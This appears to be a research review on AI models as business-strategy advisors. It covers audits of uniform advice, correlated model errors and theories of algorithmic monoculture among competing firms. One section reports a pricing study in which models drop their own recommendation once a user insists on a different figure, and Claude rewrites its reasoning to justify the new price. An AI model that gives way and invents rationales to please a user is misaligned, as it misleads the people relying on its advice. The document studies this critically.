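The audit covered seven systems from six suppliers: ChatGPT and GPT-5 (through its API), both from OpenAI, plus Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, and Mistral. Each system answered each question 50 times.

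The systems leaned the same way on most of the choices. They overwhelmingly favored differentiation over commoditization, consistently favored augmenting workers over automating their jobs, and almost always put long-term performance first. They differed only on the choice between exploration and exploitation, where ChatGPT favored exploration.

The researchers then ran more than 15,000 trials to see whether different prompts would change ChatGPT's answers. They reversed the options, told the model it was the manager, asked for pros and cons, and promised a reward for success. None of these changes reduced the preference for differentiation or augmentation by 2% or more. On the other five choices, prompts shifted answers by 22% on average, sometimes toward the usual answer and sometimes away from it. Most of that shift came from reversing the options, which made the usual answer 19% less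 likely.

More than 15,000 further trials varied the description of the company, from a bare mention of the industry to a detailed account of the organization. The descriptions covered technology startups, banks, hospitals and nonprofits, among others. This context shifted answers by 11% on average, again in both directions. If that means percentage points, a model that recommends differentiation to a typical company in 95% of runs might recommend it to a hospital in 84%. The company and the hospital would still get the same recommendation about 81% of the time.

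When ChatGPT didn't have to choose, it often recommended both options, such as differentiating and cutting costs together. Romasanta and colleagues call this the hybrid trap, because strategy scholars have long warned that companies pursuing both can end up doing neither well. The hybrid answers also complicate the main result, because a model that would recommend a mixture if allowed may lean only slightly toward one of the two pure options, yet pick it every time it has to choose. Managers can ask open questions, so the answers they get may be closer to the hybrids than to the forced choices.

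### Does uniform advice ignore the company?

Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports that the researchers who ran the audit expected varied answers if the models were responding to the details of each situation. But that expectation holds only if the right answer differs among the companies and the descriptions show which answer each one needs.

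If differentiation is the better choice for 80 of 100 companies, but their descriptions don't reveal which 80, the best advisor would recommend it to all 100 and be right 80 times. More varied advice would be worse, since an advisor that recommended differentiation to 80 companies picked at random would be right about 68 times. If the descriptions did identify the other 20 companies, recommending differentiation to everyone would be a mistake in those 20 cases.

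The audit recorded what the models chose but had no independent measure of what each company should have done. Romasanta and colleagues point out that Walmart and Costco built large businesses on low costs, as Michael Porter's theory of strategy allows. These examples are good evidence that differentiation isn't always right, but they don't show which of the audited companies should have rejected it.

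The wording may also have made the options unequal. The article describes commoditization as accepting "price-taker status", which few managers would choose. A prompt that described it as having "the lowest costs in the industry" might get a different answer. Romasanta and colleagues attribute the models' preferences to their training data, in which words such as "differentiation" and "collaboration" have positive associations. McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, similarly argues that language models are sensitive to how often patterns occur in their training text. Describing the same strategies in plainer words would test whether the models favor the strategy or its label.

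A sharper test would change one fact that ought to reverse the advice. For example, an auditor could describe a cement maker with the lowest costs in its region, then the same company with the highest costs and a patented product. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) ran a similar test on household finances, using recent models that included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Mistral Large 4. When a household's answer to a question about risk changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, compared with only 0.6 to 4.2 points when the same question was asked twice. Models can therefore respond strongly to a fact that is directly relevant to the decision. An industry label is less directly relevant to whether a company should differentiate, which may partly explain the small effect of context in the strategy audit.

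Models also disagree on some forced choices. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Your Choice of AI Shapes Your Decisions* reports a test in which eight models had to choose between informally handling and reporting a colleague who might be impaired at work. Mistral never recommended reporting in the main test, even where patients or air passengers might be at risk, while Gemini moved sharply toward reporting as the danger rose. Switching Mistral to an extended reasoning mode reversed its advice in a high-risk aviation case. Two companies that use the same model with different settings could therefore get opposite recommendations.

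A model that favors collaboration as a general strategy may not recommend it in a specific decision either. Romasanta and colleagues expect models to recommend collaboration repeatedly. But according to *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, models tend to reason like the coldly rational players of game theory and might advise a company to undercut a rival at the risk of a price war.

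Choi, in *Exploring Bias and Flexibility in LLM Strategic Decision-Making*, found another broad preference in six scenarios based on Tesla's history. The models chose technology leadership too often, and their choices changed when the prompt named the company. Choi treats this change as brand bias, but the name also brings in information about the company from the model's training data, some of which may be relevant. If that data includes how Tesla's story turned out, the model's choices aren't predictions.

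The strategy audit is therefore good evidence that several leading models shared preferences when the question was short and the options were fixed, but weaker evidence that they ignored facts that should have changed their advice. The full prompts would help settle this, but the Harvard Business Review article doesn't print them. Nobody appears to have published a repeat on newer models, and Romasanta and colleagues warn that the preferences may change when companies update their models.

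### When a manager's own number comes back as advice

In practice, companies rarely send identical prompts, and a manager who asks for a recommendation may already have mentioned a preferred answer. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef tested the effect of mentioning a preferred answer in July 2026, using more than 350,000 recommendations from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The models had to price a premium T-shirt for an online brand, given the unit cost of $12, the target profit margin and the price ranges of competing products.

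Without a suggestion, Claude's median price was $65 and GPT's was $58. The researchers then added one sentence attributing a different price to someone, such as an intern, a manager or the consulting firm McKinsey. The anchoring index, calculated here with averages instead of medians, is the change in a model's price divided by the change in the suggested price. Claude's average price was $11.79 higher when the suggestion was $78 than when it was $52, so its index is 11.79 / 26, or 0.45.

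| Suggested prices | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| About 20% below and above the model's usual price | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| About 55% below and above | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| $10 and $160 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Both models gave less weight to suggested prices that made less economic sense, as a good advisor should. Claude also changed its answer more when the suggestion came from a more credible source. When the suggested price was $52, attributing it to McKinsey lowered Claude's average by $7.92, compared with $2.66 for an intern. Some of this movement may be a reasonable response to a hint.

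Challenging an answer had a much larger effect. After the model gave its own price, the researchers asked whether it was sure and added that someone had suggested a different figure. If the model didn't adopt that figure, they repeated the suggestion up to four more times, with growing insistence. The table shows how often the models finally recommended exactly the suggested price.

| Suggested price (Claude / GPT) | Claude, one challenge | Claude, up to five | GPT, one challenge | GPT, up to five |
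|---|---|---|---|---|
| $78 / $70 | 97.5% | 100% | 32.1% | 68.1% |
| $100 / $90 | 63.6% | 99.3% | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| $160 | 12.6% | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
| $1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The source of the suggestion now made little difference. After one challenge, Claude adopted the $78 price about 95% of the time when an intern had suggested it and almost 100% of the time when McKinsey had. This is hard to explain as a sensible response to a hint. Claude also changed its reasons to fit the new price. In one conversation, it first recommended $48 as a competitive price for a premium basic. After hearing that an intern had suggested $160, it recommended $160 and called the shirt a luxury product.

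Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that simply asking "Are you sure?" can overturn a recommendation. But their challenges always included the suggested price, so the experiment can't show what the question would do alone.

Suppose a manager privately favors $78 and plans to settle halfway between that figure and the AI's. If the manager doesn't mention the $78, Claude recommends about $64 on average and the final price is $71. If the manager mentions it at the start, Claude recommends about $70 and the final price is $74. If the manager brings it up as a challenge, Claude will almost certainly recommend $78, which makes the final price $78.

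In the last case, the manager appears to have a second opinion that confirms the first. The AI has added only confidence and a written argument, which may be what the board sees. The weight of advice is undefined here, so it can't reveal the problem. If the finance director then runs the same check and mentions the manager's figure, the board may count three opinions in favor of $78, although all three came from one hunch.

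Anchoring makes the advice given to rival companies less alike. Managers at two firms who mention $52 and $78 would get average recommendations of about $58 and $70, whereas both would get about $64 if they mentioned no figure. The added difference comes only from the managers' own figures, so each firm loses some of the independent check it wanted from the AI.

Giving the models less information did not reduce anchoring. When the researchers removed the target margin and the customer acquisition cost, Claude adopted the $78 suggestion exactly in 27% of runs, up from 15%. This could be reasonable, since a suggestion is more useful to an advisor who has little other information.

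The experiment covers one product and two models, both among the smaller ones their makers offer, so suggested prices may influence stronger models less. The researchers also tested Gemini 3 Flash, which showed little or no consistent response to the suggested prices, but they left it out of the main analysis because its answers were unreliable. The two models in the tables are therefore not a representative sample of AI models.

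### Whether models make the same mistakes

Two good advisors will often agree because both are right, so agreement alone isn't a problem. A company that checks one model's forecast against another's needs to know whether the two models tend to be wrong on the same cases. If they do, the second model will often confirm the first one's mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined models' multiple-choice answers on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company matched more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that switching between leading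 suppliers may offer less protection against shared errors than it seems to.

Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who studied from different textbooks would also choose the same wrong answer more than a third of the time. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions. The models' ratings differed from human ratings in similar ways, although people can reasonably disagree about such ratings.

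Forecasting is closer to strategic work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. If three forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

3 / (1 + 2*r*) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.2

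A company that consulted all three models would therefore gain little over consulting one. The paper contrasts the correlation between the models' errors with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from research published in 2014, so the people weren't answering the same questions. Some correlation is also unavoidable when a question has a yes-or-no outcome and the error is the forecast minus the outcome. For example, forecasts of 30% and 40% for the same event are both too low if it happens and too high if it doesn't.

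*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.96, for daily stock recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek between February and November 2026. When all three gave a buy or sell recommendation on the same stock in a calm market, all three recommended buying 97% of the time. But the analysis ignores advice to hold. More than a quarter of DeepSeek's buy and sell recommendations were to sell, so most of those must have come when at least one other model recommended neither. Leaving out those cases makes the models look more alike than they were.

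Similarity is harder to measure when models write plans instead of picking options. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests and found that different models often produced very similar text. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that comparing this similarity with answers to unrelated requests was too easy a test. Between 20% and 32% of answers that addressed the same request with different ideas also passed the threshold for similarity. Two launch plans for the same product, for example, will share words such as "price" and "retailer" even if one proposes a national launch and the other a pilot. The original paper's pairs still passed the threshold two to three times as often, so the objection weakens the finding but does not refute it. The critique also found that prompting reliably made answers more varied.

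*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) found that AI providers made different commercial recommendations but tended to fail in similar ways. An auditor who compared only the recommendations would miss the similar failures.

### When being different pays

Models might give similar answers only because nobody asks them to differ. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues tested this in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) with 301 people and 16 models from 2025 and earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Participants answered 12 open questions, such as naming any city or any color. One group simply answered, another earned a reward for matching a randomly chosen partner, and a third earned a reward for differing from their partner. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

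| Incentive | Two people | Two copies of one model | Pairs across all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models took the incentive into account, but copies of the same model still gave matching answers almost seven times as often as people did when a match meant losing the reward. In their written reasoning, the models often looked for an obscure answer. Two copies that reason alike can settle on the same obscure answer, so a company that asks for an unconventional strategy may get the same one as a rival using the same model.

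Match rates varied widely between models. When models were rewarded for giving different answers, copies of Gemma 3 27B matched 93% of the time, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched only 11% and 12% of the time. Excluding Gemma lowers the average for copies from 27% to 23%. Two other changes lowered it much more. Using different models instead of copies cut the rate to 8%, and asking each model to list up to 100 answers and pick one at random cut the rate between copies to 12%.

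In this game, every city was equally good as long as the partner chose another, but some business strategies are better than others. A company that picks at random from 100 strategies will differ from its rivals, but probably with a bad strategy. The experiment shows that models have trouble differing when doing so doesn't require a worse choice, but it doesn't test how they would trade quality against difference.

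*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a market in which the options differed in quality. Fifty AI agents, running on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, chose among 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days. When all three models faced the same market, their most common first choice on the first day was the same company, which attracted up to 76% of requests. That company may simply have made the best offer, since a fixed scoring formula with no AI also concentrated demand strongly.

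The favorite trucking company couldn't serve everyone, so its price rose and some agents turned to competitors. Dividing the agents among the three AI suppliers had no clearly detectable effect on the concentration of demand. Showing agents how much capacity each company had left, which reflected what others had already chosen, reduced concentration by a third.

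## Theory of what happens when many firms consult the same model

The audits suggest that rival companies may well get similar advice from AI, even when they use different suppliers. This is algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models with shared parts. Theory can show when monoculture harms or helps firms, but each result depends on assumptions about how firms compete and learn.

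### When every firm fails at once

Suppose ten firms each decide whether to launch a product, and each makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all follow one model that is wrong 10% of the time, each firm makes half as many mistakes, but the probability that all ten are wrong rises to one in ten.

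Each firm is better off, but a bank that has lent to all ten firms may not be. Suppose each wrong choice costs the bank $10 million, and six or more wrong choices would bankrupt it.

| | Firms decide independently | Firms follow one model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given firm is wrong | 20% | 10% |
| Bank's average loss | $20 million | $10 million |
| Chance that six or more firms are wrong | 0.6% | 10% |

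The shared model halves the bank's average loss but makes bankruptcy about 16 times as likely. Spreading the same loans over 1,000 firms would almost eliminate the risk if the firms decided independently, but wouldn't reduce it if they all followed one model. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) similarly argues that adding more AI agents to financial markets can't average away the correlated part of their behavior.

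Partial reliance on the model makes it much less likely that every firm is wrong at once, but only slightly less likely that most are. Suppose each of ten firms follows the model 72% of the time, matching the flip rate in the Claude Code trial, and otherwise uses its own judgment. All ten are then wrong together only 0.8% of the time. But when the model is wrong, about eight of the ten firms are still wrong on average, so the chance that six or more are wrong falls only from 10% to 9.5%.

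*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures joint failure separately from accuracy. It divides the rate at which all the decision-makers fail the same person by the rate expected if their failures were independent. If two firms each misjudge 10% of applicants, they would both misjudge 1% of applicants if their errors were independent. If they both misjudge 4%, the ratio is 4.

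Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably raised this ratio on three datasets. Sharing a foundation model, which developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. Failures overlapped more when developers only trained a simple classifier on top of the model than when they adjusted the model itself. The study used CLIP and RoBERTa, which are much older than today's foundation models. Still, the result suggests that how companies customize a shared model can affect how often their systems fail together.

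### When a better ranking leaves both firms worse off

In the bank's case, the danger is an occasional disaster. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared model can also make firms worse off on average, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgment. In their setup, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm either makes its own private ranking of the candidates or uses a more accurate ranking available to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

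The model also fits acquisitions, because only one firm can buy each target. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, the shared ranking puts A first and C second, while Firm 1's private ranking puts B first. If Firm 1 uses its own ranking and Firm 2 uses the shared one, Firm 1 gets B and Firm 2 gets A. If both use the shared ranking, one gets A, the other gets C, and nobody takes B. Suppose these are acquisition targets, with A worth $100 million, B worth $50 million and C worth nothing. The firms would gain a total of $150 million if they used different rankings and $100 million if they both used the shared one.

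One case can't show that sharing is worse on average, because the private ranking will sometimes be the mistaken one. Comparing averages requires a rule for how often each mistake occurs. Kleinberg and Raghavan use several, including the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. Suppose each wrongly ordered pair divides the probability of a private ranking by 2 and that of the shared ranking by 2.17. The best target then comes first 57% of the time in a private ranking and 60% of the time in the shared one. The table shows a firm's average gain in millions of dollars.

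| | Rival uses its private ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its private ranking | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm gains more with the shared ranking, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each gets $61.8 million, less than the $62.1 million each would get if both used private rankings. The second buyer is then choosing from the same list that determined the first purchase, so that buyer brings no new evidence about the remaining targets. A private ranking would give the second buyer an independent chance to notice that B is better than C.

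The general proof needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each list's first choice must be better on average than its second. As a result, the firm that hires second prefers an independent ranking to an equally accurate shared one. Second, that firm must do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking, which more often leaves a good candidate available.

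Suppose the shared ranking starts out as accurate as a private one and gradually improves. At some level of accuracy, a firm whose rival uses the shared ranking does equally well with either one. If both firms went back to private rankings at that point, whichever hired second would do better because its rival would be less accurate, so both firms would gain on average. If the shared ranking improves slightly more, each firm strictly prefers it, but both are still worse off than if neither used it.

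The loss is usually small. In the acquisition example, it occurs only if the shared ranking puts the best target first about 59.3% to 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the shared ranking would do better with its own, while above it both firms gain from sharing. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4% in one case with three candidates. In another case, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 with the shared ranking and 0.552 without it.

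Whether sharing a ranking causes a loss also depends on the kind of error in it. Under the Plackett–Luce model, another standard way to generate imperfect rankings, sharing causes no loss. In one case with 15 candidates, the firm that hires second does better with the shared ranking than with an equally accurate private one.

Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest that the same problem could cause investors to overlook promising entrepreneurs. The model applies less directly to choosing a market, because two firms can enter the same one. The second firm doesn't have to settle for the next market on the list, but it may have to share customers with its rival.

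Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, show that when each firm chooses the advice best for itself, the firms together achieve at least half the total value of the best possible arrangement. This holds for any number of firms and sources of advice.

This follows from comparing the firms' actual hires with the candidates each firm would hire in that best arrangement. If rivals' actual choices would already have taken at least half the value of those candidates, the firms as a group are already getting that half. Otherwise, more than half would still be available, and firms could expect to get at least that much by switching advice. If no firm wants to switch, they must already be getting at least as much.

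The guarantee requires that a ranking be at least as likely to order any two candidates correctly as incorrectly. If advice can be arbitrarily biased, there is no limit on the loss. The guarantee also requires that no candidate has a negative value, but acquisitions can lose money. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that when values can be negative, firms sharing a ranking can lose money overall even if the best arrangement would have been profitable.

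### The case for sharing a model

Raghavan later co-wrote a partial defense of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which considers three groups of objections, mostly using hiring as the example.

The best-known objection is that a shared algorithm could reject the same people everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants go without a job whether or not firms share an algorithm. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one in three chance of going without a job either way. They also doubt that sharing generally makes the exclusion of an entire social group more likely, since that depends on how biased the available algorithms are.

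This reply is weaker for investment, because investors don't have to fund a fixed number of startups. Suppose ten investors each reject the half of startups that score below a fixed threshold. If their scores are independent, a given startup has about a 0.1% chance of being rejected by all ten. If they share a score, the chance is 50%. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that fixed thresholds change the result. But separate scores aren't necessarily better, since many of the extra startups that get funded could be bad investments.

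A second objection is that applicants can more easily game a single algorithm. A startup could tailor its pitch to one model and impress every investor. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if investors used separate models, the startup could still tailor its pitch to one investor, and it may need only one. A shared score that averages several models would be harder to manipulate.

They take more seriously the objection that firms with separate algorithms have more information in total. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that made independent estimates hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate. Firms that shared the average of all the independent estimates did best, because every decision used all the information. But to produce that average, firms would have to keep making their own estimates and pool them. Competitors may refuse, and pooling can raise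 antitrust concerns, as in the RealPage case.

Hedden and Raghavan also reply that separate algorithms already make many of the same mistakes, so real firms would lose less independent information by sharing one than these models imply. Measurements showing that language models make similar errors support this. They add that firms can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm misses, which gives them a reason to seek other information. But in the acquisition example, both firms prefer the shared ranking even though they would do better if neither used it, so this incentive doesn't always prevent the loss.

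### Consistency and exploration

Sharing a model is most clearly useful when decisions differ for arbitrary reasons. Suppose two offices of a company assess identical proposals, and one approves 60% while the other approves 40% because its managers are stricter. If both offices used a shared model with one standard, a proposal's chances would no longer depend on which office received it. Hedden and Raghavan point out that some flaws would also be easier to find and fix, because outcomes would depend directly on one algorithm.

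Making the same choice helps companies when they need to coordinate, for example when suppliers choose a common connector, but it can hurt them when variety is valuable. Ballestero and colleagues suggest that what makes language models good at coordinating could also make such systems fragile.

Variety is valuable partly because it lets firms discover better options. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture. In their model, people choose between two options whose success rates are unknown. Each person picks the option with the better record so far, and nobody tries the other just to learn about it. If the better option has an unlucky start, everyone who sees the same record may abandon it for good.

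Firms are less likely to all abandon the better option when groups of them keep separate records. Suppose five groups each test it without sharing results, and each group has a 30% chance of wrongly abandoning it. All five groups would abandon it only 0.2% of the time, whereas firms with one shared record would all abandon it 30% of the time. The groups that abandon the better option still lose by keeping their results separate, and they benefit from the other groups' discovery only if they eventually learn of it.

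Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate records identify the better option more often than a shared record does. The proof assumes that everyone can choose the same option and that nobody experiments deliberately. Many online platforms do experiment, and even small differences in people's preferences can produce enough variety in their choices. Hiring also forces some exploration, because firms can't all hire the same person. Even so, in Hedden and Raghavan's simulations of hiring, separate information outperformed a single shared source of similar quality.

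### How variety declines over time

Firms and employees can also become more alike gradually by learning from a common source. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, modeled this within a single organization. In the model, the world consists of 30 facts, each either 1 or −1. Fifty people each start with random beliefs about some of these facts, and the organization's official set of beliefs, called its code, starts out empty.

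In each period, people adopt the code's beliefs with some probability, and the code moves toward the majority view of the people whose beliefs are more accurate than its own. Nobody observes the facts directly. Eventually everyone shares the code's beliefs, including the wrong ones, and learning stops because no differing beliefs remain to correct the code.

Organizations in the model end up knowing more when people adopt the code slowly, because the code can learn only from people who disagree with it. But fast learners know more in the short run and benefit from the slow learners' disagreement, so nobody has an obvious incentive to learn slowly. Replacing some people with newcomers can help too. Newcomers know less on average than the people they replace, but they are sometimes right where the code is wrong.

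Newcomers matter most when the facts change. March gave each fact a 2% chance of reversing in every period. With no turnover, the code's accuracy rose at first, then fell to the level of chance. When each person had a 10% chance of being replaced in every period, the code stayed moderately accurate. This benefit depends on hiring people whose beliefs don't already match the code.

A company's AI assistant could play a role similar to that of the code in March's model if employees adopted its answers and the company retrained it on their work. March's result would then apply only if the assistant learned nothing directly from outside the company. A planning assistant that also learned from actual sales could correct a mistake that every planner shared.

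March also shows why a firm might want to be less predictable than its rivals. Suppose a firm's performance follows the same bell curve as its rivals', with a standard deviation of 1. It adopts a system that raises its average by 0.3 but cuts its standard deviation to 0.7. Its chance of beating a single rival rises from 50% to about 60%, but its chance of beating all of 99 rivals falls from 1% to about 0.3%. A firm that only needs to stay in business might accept this trade, but a firm in a market where the winner takes nearly everything might not. The calculation assumes the firms' results are independent.

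*Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026) simulates an industry of 100 firms. Each firm makes 48 yes-or-no decisions whose effects depend on one another, so a practice that helps one firm may hurt another. Firms first improve by changing one decision at a time. When no single change helps, they can learn from others.

In one version of the simulation, firms copy some of the decisions of the best-performing firm they can see. In another, they consult a shared catalog of practices common among leading firms, and each adopts the one that would work best for it. The table shows the share of firms with a unique set of decisions at the start and end of the second half of the simulation.

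| How firms learn | Round 200 | Round 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the best firm they can see | 98.0% | 83.9% |
| Choose from a shared catalog | 97.5% | 91.5% |

Neither method had a detectable advantage at round 200, but by round 400 the catalog had also led to better discoveries. The two methods differ in where practices come from and in whether firms test how well those practices fit, so the comparison can't show which difference matters more.

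Having more practices to choose from helped little when firms were already alike, because similar firms had produced similar practices. Comparing ten practices instead of one improved the best solution found by 0.0091 in the most varied industries and by only 0.0004 in the least varied, on a scale where the best solutions scored about 0.7.

Variety among firms is not always a sign of success, though. When Almirall and Tucci forced firms to adopt the most widespread practice, every firm ended up with a unique set of decisions, but the industry found worse solutions. The practice suited firms badly, and they made different changes to compensate.

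They also tested a sudden change in which practices worked. Immediately afterward, 93.4% of the practices in the catalog were still common enough among leading firms to qualify, although they no longer indicated what would work. An AI system that recommends whatever successful companies do could lag behind a changing market in the same way. The change improved the best solution in the most uniform industries, where firms had run out of easy improvements, and worsened it in the most varied ones, which still finished ahead.

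These results come from a simulation in which firms never enter or leave the market, set prices or respond strategically to rivals. Almirall and Tucci present generative AI only as an analogy, and the simulation included no AI model.

### When prices and capacity respond

Markets can partly reverse an initial consensus, as happened in a freight simulation by Ezaki and colleagues. Its agents ran on GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each day, every agent ranked three trucking companies, and its shipment went to the first one with room. When agents using the GPT model could see all 20 companies, the three most popular received 79% of first choices on the first day. By the end of the month, the top three's share of recent first choices had settled at about 42%, still well above the 18% that random choice would produce.

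Demand spread out because full trucking companies turned shipments away and raised their prices, by 20% a day if demand was three times capacity. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices adjust more slowly, the favorite lost its lead more slowly but ended with about the same share, so demand apparently spread out mostly because full companies turned shipments away.

This correction raised the average price customers paid from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit of freight and halved their benefit after shipping costs. Showing agents each company's remaining capacity reduced crowding and roughly doubled customers' benefit compared with the standard simulation.

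Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, reach a similar conclusion about employers who share an algorithm. Employers compete for the same people if each pursues the highest-scoring applicants, but if they take competition into account, they spread out across applicants and come close to the best possible outcome. Employers generally can't tell from their own records how many others are pursuing an applicant, so the hiring platform would have to provide that information.

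The length of the list also mattered in the freight market. When agents using the GPT model saw ten or fewer companies, the top three companies' final share stayed between 26% and 31%, partly because different agents saw different companies. That share rose to 43% when agents saw all 20. With the Claude model, it stayed between 25% and 31% at every list length, so the choice of model can matter even when models initially agree on a favorite.

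All the agents used the same prompt template, and Ezaki and colleagues regard the agreement on the first day as an upper bound. Companies with different contracts, data and instructions would probably agree less. The later correction depends on the agents being able to choose again every day. A company that builds a factory because an AI recommended a market can't move it the next morning when it finds its rivals received the same recommendation.

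## Investment records and signs of convergence among firms

Venture capital offers some of the best records of how real firms' choices change after they start using algorithms, because databases list which startups each firm funded and what became of them. Dozens of venture capital firms were already using algorithms to score startups when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Evidence on language models is more recent and comes mainly from Chinese companies' investments and financial analysts' reports.

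### Venture capital firms that score startups

*Data-driven Investors* (Bonelli, 2023) studied how machine learning changed which startups venture capital firms funded. The firms had built their own platforms to track startups and score them using patterns in the outcomes of earlier startups.

Bonelli used job postings to infer when firms adopted this technology, as Crumling notes in *Breaking Network Barriers in the Era of Data-Driven Venture Capitalists* (2024). A firm that builds its own platform needs data specialists, but its job postings only roughly show when it started using the technology. A firm might advertise for a data scientist a year before its platform works, or buy scores from another company without hiring anyone. Some users are therefore counted as non-users and vice versa, which usually makes the technology's effect look smaller than it is.

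Bonelli measured how familiar a startup's business was by comparing its description with those of startups in the same industry that had already received venture capital. Bonelli calls this measure backward-similarity in an HEC Paris interview, *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs* (2025). An app that delivers groceries within an hour would score high if investors had already funded several apps that deliver restaurant meals, while a company that grows building materials from fungus would probably score low.

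After adopting the technology, firms made a larger share of their investments in startups that resembled earlier ones. Within that group, they got better at picking startups that survived and raised more money. But they became less likely to fund startups that later had a rare major success, such as a stock market listing or a highly cited patent.

Mazet Sonilhac, in *Looking at venture capitalists in the rearview mirror*, explains that models trained on past startups may judge radically different ones poorly. Major successes are also rare, so a model has few examples to learn from. In an invented portfolio of 20 startups, suppose 2% of familiar startups and 6% of new kinds of startup become major successes. The algorithm raises the survival rate of the familiar startups the firm picks from 50% to 60%, while new kinds still survive 30% of the time. If the firm then picks more familiar startups,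 it can expect fewer failures but also fewer major successes.

| | Familiar startups | New kinds of startup | Expected survivors | Expected major successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| After adoption | 15 | 5 | 10.5 | 0.6 |

The firm gains 2.5 survivors and loses 0.2 major successes. This leaves it worse off if a major success is worth more than 12.5 ordinary survivors, which is plausible in venture capital, where a few investments produce most of the returns.

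*Data-Driven Venture Capital (DDVC)* (2021), a talk abstract, reports a more favorable result. It compared matched portfolios and found that firms tended to have more successful exits, or sales of their stakes, after adopting a data-driven strategy. Many exits are modest acquisitions, so a firm could have more exits and still miss the rare startups that matter most in Bonelli's study.

### Did the technology cause the change?

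A firm that already wanted safer investments might hire data scientists to find them. Its portfolio would change after the hiring, but the algorithm wouldn't be the original cause. Bonelli therefore looked for an event that gave some firms more reason to automate, regardless of what they wanted to fund.

The launch of Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power over the internet, made software and web businesses cheaper to start, so more of them appeared. Venture capital firms in those industries then had more startups to evaluate, and because partners have limited time, automation became more attractive. If these firms shifted toward familiar startups more than firms in less affected industries did, automation is a likely explanation.

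The argument assumes that Amazon's service didn't change investments in some other way. Cheaper startups might have encouraged investors to make many small investments instead of a few large ones. New founders might also have copied existing businesses. If imitators rose from 50% to 70% of all web startups, even an investor who picked at random would fund more of them. Bonelli describes the variation in automation as "plausibly exogenous", meaning that it probably didn't depend on what investors already wanted, and concludes that the results suggest causation.

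Backward-similarity compares a startup with earlier startups, not one firm's portfolio with another's, so even if the effect is causal, it doesn't show that venture capital firms became more like one another. If one firm funded more delivery apps and another funded more payroll software, both would score higher on backward-similarity, but their portfolios would have nothing in common.

The data also don't show that anyone anchored on a score. A partner might have seen a high score and given it too much weight, or the platform might have left unusual startups off the list so that the partner never considered them. Either would produce the same investments.

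### How a search can widen and narrow at once

Crumling studied 927 American venture capital firms from 2010 to 2022 and found that data technology broadened their search. Crumling used employment records from Crunchbase and LinkedIn to identify each firm's first data-related hire and treated that as the date of adoption, excluding data scientists hired to help startups the firm already owned.

Venture capital in the United States is concentrated in California, Massachusetts and New York, and investors find many startups through people they know. After adopting data technology, firms made 15% more investments a year outside those three states, or about half an investment more. In areas with fewer than 25 venture capital investments over the previous five years, the increase was 60%, from about one investment every four years to two every five years.

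Firms also became less dependent on familiar industries. Those that had made more than 40% of their investments in one industry became about 40% more likely to invest in a different one.

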